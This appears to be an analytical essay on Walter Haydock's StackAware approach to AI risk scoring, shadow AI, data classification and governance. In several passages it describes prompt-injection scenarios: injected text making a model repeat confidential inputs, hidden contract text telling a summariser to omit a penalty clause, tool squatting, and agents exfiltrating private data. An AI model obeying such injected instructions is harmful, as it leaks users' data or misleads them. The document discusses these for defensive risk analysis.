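There is no established place to record weaknesses common to AI models in general. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the open-source AI Vulnerability Database had 40 public vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023, and covers development rather than systems in use. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes the reporting of AI flaws as fragmented and says a single flaw often affects several models or providers. A catalogue organised by product and version handles such flaws badly. The CVE Program recently gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign identifiers, but Cybersecurity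 Dive explains that this is for flaws their models discover in certain software.

### AIRSS

Eight days after attacking CISA's proposal, Haydock offered an alternative in StackAware's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Scoring System (AIRSS)*. He wrote that CVEs and CVSS would not work for AI models and proposed a quantitative way to measure the cybersecurity risk of AI systems. He said he was building it in public so that others could help improve it.

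In the second instalment, on 13 November 2023, Haydock said that a company must set its business requirements and then its security requirements before anyone can score or discuss the risk of a given model. The business requirements cover the type of output the company expects, its format and its use. The security requirements cover who may see which outputs, and under which conditions. Haydock also gave the exact version of his example model, the June 2023 release of GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is sensible, because a success rate measured on one version may not hold for the next.

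The order he chose is the best part of the proposal. Two companies could use the same model, one to answer questions about a published brochure and the other to answer questions about payroll. If an injection that made the model repeat everything the application had given it worked 2% of the time at both, the first company would lose nothing, since the brochure is public, but the second would expose its salaries. A score for the model alone could not distinguish the two cases. The CVE rules also depend on the particular system, because a flaw qualifies only if it breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and somebody has to decide what that system guarantees.

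Haydock's summaries describe these requirements without giving a formula for the score. A standard risk calculation would multiply the expected number of attempts by the success rate and the cost of each success. With 50 attempts a year, a 2% success rate and a cost of $20,000 per success, the payroll assistant's expected loss is $20,000 a year. The brochure assistant's is close to zero. A company can measure the success rate by testing, but it would mostly be guessing the number of attempts and the cost, and a score to two decimal places could hide how rough those guesses are.

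AIRSS doesn't seem to have caught on. No later episode summary mentions it or names a company that used it, and the podcast turned increasingly to ISO 42001 and AI law.

### From a chatbot to connected agents

Haydock continued to test real systems. In November 2024, he described StackAware's work for Embold Health, an American company whose chatbot, the Embold Virtual Assistant, helps patients find doctors. Before the launch, StackAware assessed the chatbot's risks and carried out a penetration test, an authorised attack meant to find weaknesses. His summary does not give the results, so it is evidence that StackAware offers such tests, but not that the assistant resisted them.

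The assistant could draw on doctor listings and performance ratings, which limits what an attacker could steal through it. A successful injection could still harm patients by steering them towards a worse doctor, and patients may also enter health details. Under the AIRSS approach, Embold would need to say which of these outcomes counted as a security failure before a tester reported any rate.

From July 2025, Haydock discussed AI news about once a month with Steve Dufour, who had been Embold's security chief when StackAware did this work. Several of their topics involved models connected to other software. In August 2025 they covered a paper on "tool squatting", in which an attacker offers an agent a tool that imitates a trusted one, much as fraudsters register misspelt web addresses. In September they discussed ChatGPT connectors, which let ChatGPT read a user's other accounts. In February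 2026 they discussed the security of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and that was formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. The published notes list these topics without Haydock's opinions on them.

Each of these makes SRLabs' three conditions easier to meet. An email connector meets two of them, because an inbox holds private messages and anyone can send a new one. An agent that can also reply or browse the web meets the third. Running the agent on one's own computer, as OpenClaw's users do, doesn't prevent the attack, because the hostile text arrives in the content the agent reads. It may increase the damage if the computer also holds the user's files and passwords.

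On 17 September 2025, StackAware published Haydock's blog post on three risks from AI-powered no-code tools, which let people build software or automate tasks without programming. In the subtitle, he warned that "one bad run can wreck trust". The following year, researchers at the security firm RedAccess found more than 5,000 web apps that exposed sensitive company or personal data, according to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026). People had built the apps with one kind of no-code tool, AI coding tools such as Lovable and Replit, often without expertise, and left them open to the public.

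Attackers did not need prompt injection to read that data. The case supports Lai and Spring's view that basic security failures deserve attention first. So does SRLabs' experience testing AI deployments, where the easiest way in was usually an ordinary flaw, such as a debugging page left switched on or an account with too many permissions.

In 2023, the harm a chatbot could do was usually limited to writing something it shouldn't. Coding agents combine the risk of injection with the ordinary security problem of excess permissions. John Cranney of the training company Secure Code Warrior told Fortune (2025) that these agents work with the privileges of the developer who runs them, and that every new source of input is another possible route for an injection. The GitLab and Amazon records from 2026 both describe flaws that could allow injected text to make an agent run commands or code.

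Agents also change the risk calculation that Haydock wanted people to do. A chatbot user in 2023 generally had to paste in hostile text by hand, whereas an agent collects emails and web pages by itself. If better training cut an injection's success rate from 2% to 0.2% while agents raised the number of attempts from 100 to 1,000, the chance of at least one success would fall only from 87% to 86%, and each success could do far more damage.

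## Controls for companies, and how serious Haydock thinks the risks are

### Bans and shadow AI

In 2023, Samsung, Apple and JPMorgan Chase banned or restricted ChatGPT because they feared that employees would paste in source code, meeting notes and other confidential material. Haydock thinks bans are a mistake. According to KirkpatrickPrice's summary of his view, they are a common but ineffective reaction, because employees turn to tools that nobody manages. Employees' use of AI tools their employer has not approved is called shadow AI. The security vendor Trend Micro made a similar argument in 2023, saying that companies had banned popular software and devices for a decade and staff had used them anyway.

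On Cyber Sentries, Haydock cited a survey in which 8% of employees at organisations that banned ChatGPT said they still used it. He did not name the survey, so the figure is hard to check. He said the real share is probably far higher, which is reasonable because people under-report breaking rules. LayerX's 2025 figure of 77% covers employees in general, so it doesn't measure how well bans work.

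The 8% figure is a little awkward for Haydock, because if many more people would have used ChatGPT without a ban, the bans stopped most of them. But 8% is plenty to defeat a ban meant to keep every secret in. In a team of 30 where each person independently has an 8% chance of breaking the rule, the probability that nobody does is 0.92^30, or about 8%.

A better comparison would include the type of account. Suppose a company of 500 can either ban chatbots, leaving 40 people on personal accounts, or buy business accounts, which 250 people use. If the purchase ends all personal use, the ban is riskier whenever a personal user creates more than 6.25 times (250/40) the risk of a business user. If ten people keep their personal accounts, the ratio has to exceed about 8.3 (250/30). Either ratio is plausible when the personal accounts allow training by default and the business contract forbids it.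 So Haydock's case against bans depends more on the difference between accounts than on the survey.

He also says that banning AI is impossible, arguing in Forcepoint's *Navigating the Maze of AI Governance*, a summer 2025 interview, that anything more elaborate than a basic text editor now has some AI built in. This is a good argument against banning all AI, but not against banning one product. The University of Edinburgh's *AI Risk Management*, a 2026 lecture, recommends giving staff an official tool and banning personal ones, and the software company Agility CMS forbids free and personal accounts even for quick tasks. Haydock's objection applies much less to these bans, because employees have something else to use.

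He is just as critical of companies that allow everything. In *How to Set Up Your AI Governance and Risk Program*, from What's the BUZZ?, he said that about 90% of organisations either ban AI or take a "YOLO approach", and that his clients generally come from the other 10%. The 90% figure is his impression as a consultant, not a measurement.

### Policy, inventory and assessment

Haydock recommends starting with a written policy that states the company's risk appetite, meaning the amount and kind of risk it chooses to accept to pursue its goals. The policy can list permitted and forbidden uses, or sort uses into tiers. It can also commit the company to approving any tool whose assessed risk falls below a set limit.

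The next step is an inventory of every AI tool, system and model in use, including the unapproved ones. If the company hasn't enforced a policy before, Haydock suggests an amnesty, since employees who expect punishment will keep quiet and the company can't assess a tool it doesn't know about. According to StackAware's notes for an April 2026 episode, a company can't avoid constant turnover in its AI inventory. Vendors keep adding AI features, so Haydock prefers continuous monitoring, which StackAware sells, to a yearly review.

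The company then assesses how each system affects security, legal compliance and privacy. StackAware looks separately at models, at applications (a model together with its databases and user interface) and at agents, which exchange information with other systems. Models are often hard to assess, because a company that rents one seldom knows what its maker trained it on. StackAware reads whatever the maker has published and compares it with a standard that depends on the intended use. If the model falls short, StackAware records a risk for the client to address. Under its protocol, StackAware also considers whether the tool is worth the money.

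StackAware uses a different order with its own clients. Haydock said on Cyber Sentries that its engagements begin with an assessment, followed by the policy. That seems more practical, because a company can't write rules about named tools until it knows which ones people use. A company without a consultant could issue a one-page interim policy, take the inventory, and then write the full version.

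### Rules an employee can follow

Haydock complains that many AI policies are too vague to follow. Employees learn very little from a rule that AI use must be "ethical". A rule against violating intellectual property could mean that staff must not train models on copyrighted work, or that they must not use any model whose maker did so, and the second reading would rule out many commercial chatbots. He told Cyber Sentries that he suggests five levels of intellectual-property risk to guide employees, but he didn't list them there.

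He instead proposes a rule that matches a class of data to a named tool, so that employees know whether they may put a particular document into a particular chatbot. Some organisations already work this way. Defra's *Information governance*, guidance from the UK's environment department, allows its AI tools to be used only on material classified as OFFICIAL, the lowest of the British government's three levels. Agility CMS approves Microsoft 365 Copilot for what it calls Tier 3 data, but not Claude or ChatGPT, because with Copilot the data stays in the company's own Microsoft environment.

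Haydock thinks companies should usually have only two classes of data, public and confidential. Fortune (2025) gives an example with four: public, internal-only, confidential and highly restricted. Two classes are easier to remember, and employees will probably make fewer mistakes with them. But Agility's rule would be hard to write with only two. The company considers the paid team versions of Claude and ChatGPT good enough for internal work, though not for Tier 3 data. If both kinds of data were simply "confidential", Agility would have to either stop using those tools for internal work or allow Tier 3 data in them.

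Haydock also wants companies to approve or reject new tools quickly. A three-month review is effectively a ban for an employee with a deadline on Friday, who may well use the tool without waiting for approval. Haydock would combine quick decisions with training that explains the reasons for each rule.

Apart from the policy itself, he advises against separate paperwork for AI, particularly a separate AI risk register. A risk register lists a company's known risks, usually with an owner and a planned response for each. Suppose a payroll supplier adds a chatbot. Thieves could get the same salary data through the chatbot or through an ordinary break-in, and with two registers, two managers might each handle half the problem without ever discussing it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Lanes in the Road* similarly advises small and medium businesses to document who owns each risk in a "single source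 of truth".

### An invented lift company

Suppose Pellow Lifts, an imaginary company that maintains lifts in hospitals and offices, wants a chatbot to summarise its customer contracts.

Under Pellow's policy, the contracts are confidential, and staff may put confidential documents into the business version of one named chatbot but not into a personal account. During the inventory, two managers use the amnesty to admit that they have been summarising contracts in free accounts for months. Pellow also discovers that a summarising feature has been added to its document-storage software since anyone last checked. It may not need to buy a chatbot, but it must find out which AI provider the storage company uses.

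The assessment shows that a dishonest customer could hide text in the parts of the contract it writes, telling the model to leave a penalty clause out of the summary. Some hospitals may also have forbidden Pellow to share their terms with other firms, which would include an AI provider. The contracts also list the names and telephone numbers of site managers, which a summary doesn't need. In Scrut's *AI With a Pinch of Responsibility*, Haydock's privacy advice is to limit the data a company collects and processes, so Pellow could remove those details before using the model.

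The most expensive problem might be ordinary error. Suppose the chatbot summarises 400 contracts a year and saves $50,000 of staff time, but 1% of the summaries omit something important, and each omission costs Pellow $10,000. The expected loss is 400 × 0.01 × $10,000, or $40,000 a year.

### Accept, avoid, mitigate or transfer

According to Haydock, a company can respond to any risk in only four ways, alone or in combination, and AI has not added a fifth. It can accept the risk, avoid it by not doing the risky thing, mitigate it by making the loss rarer or smaller, or transfer the cost to someone else. With some more invented prices, Pellow's choices look like this:

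| Response | What Pellow does | Expected yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Uses the summaries unchecked | $50,000 − $40,000 = $10,000 |
| Mitigate | Pays $6,000 for checks that catch 90% of the errors | $50,000 − $6,000 − $4,000 = $40,000 |
| Transfer | Pays $45,000 for insurance against all such losses | $50,000 − $45,000 = $5,000 |
| Avoid | Doesn't use the chatbot | $0 |

Checking is easily the best option. Insurance is a poor choice because these losses are small and frequent, and an insurer has to charge more than it expects to pay out. It makes more sense for a rare loss that could bankrupt the company. A supplier can also take on a risk by contract. The Edinburgh lecture gives the example of OpenAI agreeing to defend customers against intellectual-property claims. Haydock has also come across a case of risk avoidance, in which a hiring tool switches off its AI features for anyone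 in New York City so that the city's law on automated hiring won't apply.

To choose among these responses, a company needs to know how much loss it will tolerate. Haydock would generally state this as annual loss expectancy, the average loss per year in dollars, like Pellow's $40,000. He says a business with $100 million in revenue should probably accept more than $0 and shouldn't accept $1 billion. That range is very wide, and profit would be a stricter measure than revenue.

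He also describes a more advanced method, the loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance of losing more than any given amount. In his example, a company accepts a 5% chance of a $50 million loss and a 1% chance of a $100 million loss. Unlike an average, the curve distinguishes a guaranteed loss of $100,000 a year from a 1% annual chance of losing $10 million. Both average $100,000 a year, but a small company could budget for the first and might not survive the second.

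The right limit depends on the use. Haydock says the operator of a public meme generator that holds no sensitive data can reasonably accept more risk than a healthcare system, because a bad meme is embarrassing while a wrong diagnosis can kill someone. But he also thinks healthcare has an unusual amount to gain from AI, because the American system is so inefficient. He therefore wants companies to put a price on the risk of death, as the US government does for traffic accidents, and says a company that insists on zero risk of death should shut down.

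Haydock is right that every hospital already accepts some risk of death, but his method works best when the same party gets the benefit and bears the loss, as Pellow does. A patient harmed by a chatbot gets none of the operator's revenue, and the operator may pay much less in compensation than would make up for the harm. Haydock tells companies to count regulatory action and effects on society when they set their risk appetite. This helps only if they count honestly, and they have a reason to understate these risks.

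He makes a similar argument against state restrictions on mental health chatbots, such as those in New York and Utah. He thinks lawmakers ignored people who can't get a psychiatrist and whose only alternative is "nothing". The shortage of psychiatrists is a real argument against a ban, but he offered no evidence that a chatbot is better than nothing for someone who is suicidal, which is a medical question.

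### Who decides

StackAware's October 2023 episode *Who should make cyber risk management decisions?* concludes that none of the cybersecurity, compliance or legal staff should have the final say on a risk. Haydock had already talked to Garrison (2023) that June about business executives owning AI security risk, in *How to Ensure Secure Governance for Generative AI*. He told What's the BUZZ? that every AI system needs a business owner who is accountable for what it does, with governance specialists advising. At Pellow, that owner would probably be whoever runs customer contracts.

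His reason is that the business owner understands the trade-offs, whereas a security team may be more cautious than the company as a whole. A security chief gets blamed for a leak but gets little credit for the hours a chatbot saves. A business owner could just as easily be biased the other way. For example, a sales director with a bonus at stake may approve a tool with little scrutiny if its failures would mainly harm customers or another department.

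British government guidance divides the work in much the same way but gives the specialists more authority. In the UK government's *Responding to and mitigating security risks*, security professionals direct the choice of protections, and the senior responsible owner and the service owner approve the plan. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* has senior leaders set the risk appetite, so the sales director would be free to choose only within that limit.

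### Haydock on hype

Haydock is more relaxed about AI risk in general than his warnings about particular risks might suggest. In *MRM Episode 119*, the host of the Mastering Risk Management Podcast summarises him as saying that people should not over-hype AI risk, that it is another risk with some new characteristics, and that traditional methods will help a great deal. "It's not magic," he told Forcepoint, but he added that AI brings new capabilities that many people don't yet understand. In StackAware's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Security Policy*, a free template he released in the GPT-4 period, he wrote that the productivity of generative AI tools "more than compensates" for their potential risks. He says StackAware helps clients "optimize" risk because nobody can eliminate it.

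On Cyber Sentries, Haydock named data leakage, intellectual property and reputation as the three main concerns, and said that reputation affects the most companies. His example was Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a claim. The airline argued that the chatbot didn't speak for it, and lost. No attacker was involved, and a company with no secrets could have the same problem.

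In the April 2026 episode, Haydock and a colleague considered whether five things were over-hyped, under-hyped or properly hyped: running AI locally, AI governance tools, model benchmarks, a light-touch approach to governance, and Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic. StackAware's notes list the topics but not the verdicts. His earlier statements suggest some of the answers. He has called it a myth that self-hosting is necessarily more secure, so he probably finds local AI somewhat over-hyped. He told Forcepoint that companies concentrate on tools before they have the right people and processes, which suggests he thinks the same of governance tools. He told Cyber Sentries that he would like a light-touch federal law that overrides state laws. These statements reveal little about his views on benchmarks or Mythos.

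On That Tech Pod's *The New Security Layer*, Haydock separated real AI risks from "the odd glitches everyone loves to talk about", but the description doesn't specify which risks he put in each group.

### Whether the advice works

StackAware sells assessments, governance programmes and monitoring, so Haydock benefits when companies believe they need these services. Some of what he says and does goes against that interest. He gives away a policy template, although people who download it also join his mailing list. He tells companies to use their existing risk processes instead of building new ones for AI. When the host of What's the BUZZ? suggested that ISO 42001 certification was the bare minimum for any company, Haydock corrected him and put legal compliance first, voluntary frameworks second and certification last.

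ISO 42001 describes how to build a management system for AI, including a policy, risk assessments, internal audits and technical controls. Outside auditors can certify that a company follows the standard, but a certificate is evidence that the company has such a system, not that its chatbot can resist attacks. Haydock observed in April 2024 that auditors did not yet have strong opinions on how to deploy AI securely.

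In these interviews, Haydock gives no figures showing that companies with governance programmes have fewer incidents. Such figures would be hard to interpret. He says his clients come from the most sophisticated tenth of organisations, so they might have had fewer incidents than others even without his help. A company that starts an inventory will also discover leaks it used to miss, so its recorded incidents may rise while its real ones fall. A fair test would compare similar companies before and after some of them adopted a programme, and count incidents the same way at all of them.

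The Edinburgh lecture, which doesn't promote a consultancy, recommends much the same steps: an official tool, a policy, training and monitoring. This makes it less likely that Haydock invented them to sell his services, though it doesn't prove that they work.

Haydock's advice is weakest on prompt injection. Training employees does little against hidden instructions in an email that an agent reads by itself. The security tester Max Corbridge says in SE Radio's *Max Corbridge on Securing AI Agents* (2026) that the industry gave AI systems autonomy without first working out how to solve prompt injection. Haydock's data classes and training do address the risk of employees pasting secrets into chatbots well. James Robinson, security chief at the data security company Netskope, told Fortune that "what we have is not a technology problem, but a user challenge", which is a fair description of that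 risk.

Haydock came closest to a reply on Cyber Sentries, where he said that injection could make a customer chatbot reveal sensitive data "if you've not constructed your system correctly". This is right about a chatbot that doesn't need sensitive data, since its builder can keep the data out of reach, but it is too optimistic about an agent that needs private data to do its job. Many such agents also read untrusted content and can send data out, so they meet all three of SRLabs' conditions for data theft.

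His four responses still apply, because a company can avoid the risk by refusing to grant the whole combination. The Edinburgh lecture suggests a similar step, banning agents that can change records or read sensitive data. But if a business owner wants the agent anyway, nobody can say how many attacks to expect, and the owner can make almost any agent look acceptable by guessing a low number. Pellow could reasonably deny its contract chatbot access to email, but would then have to keep answering customers by hand.
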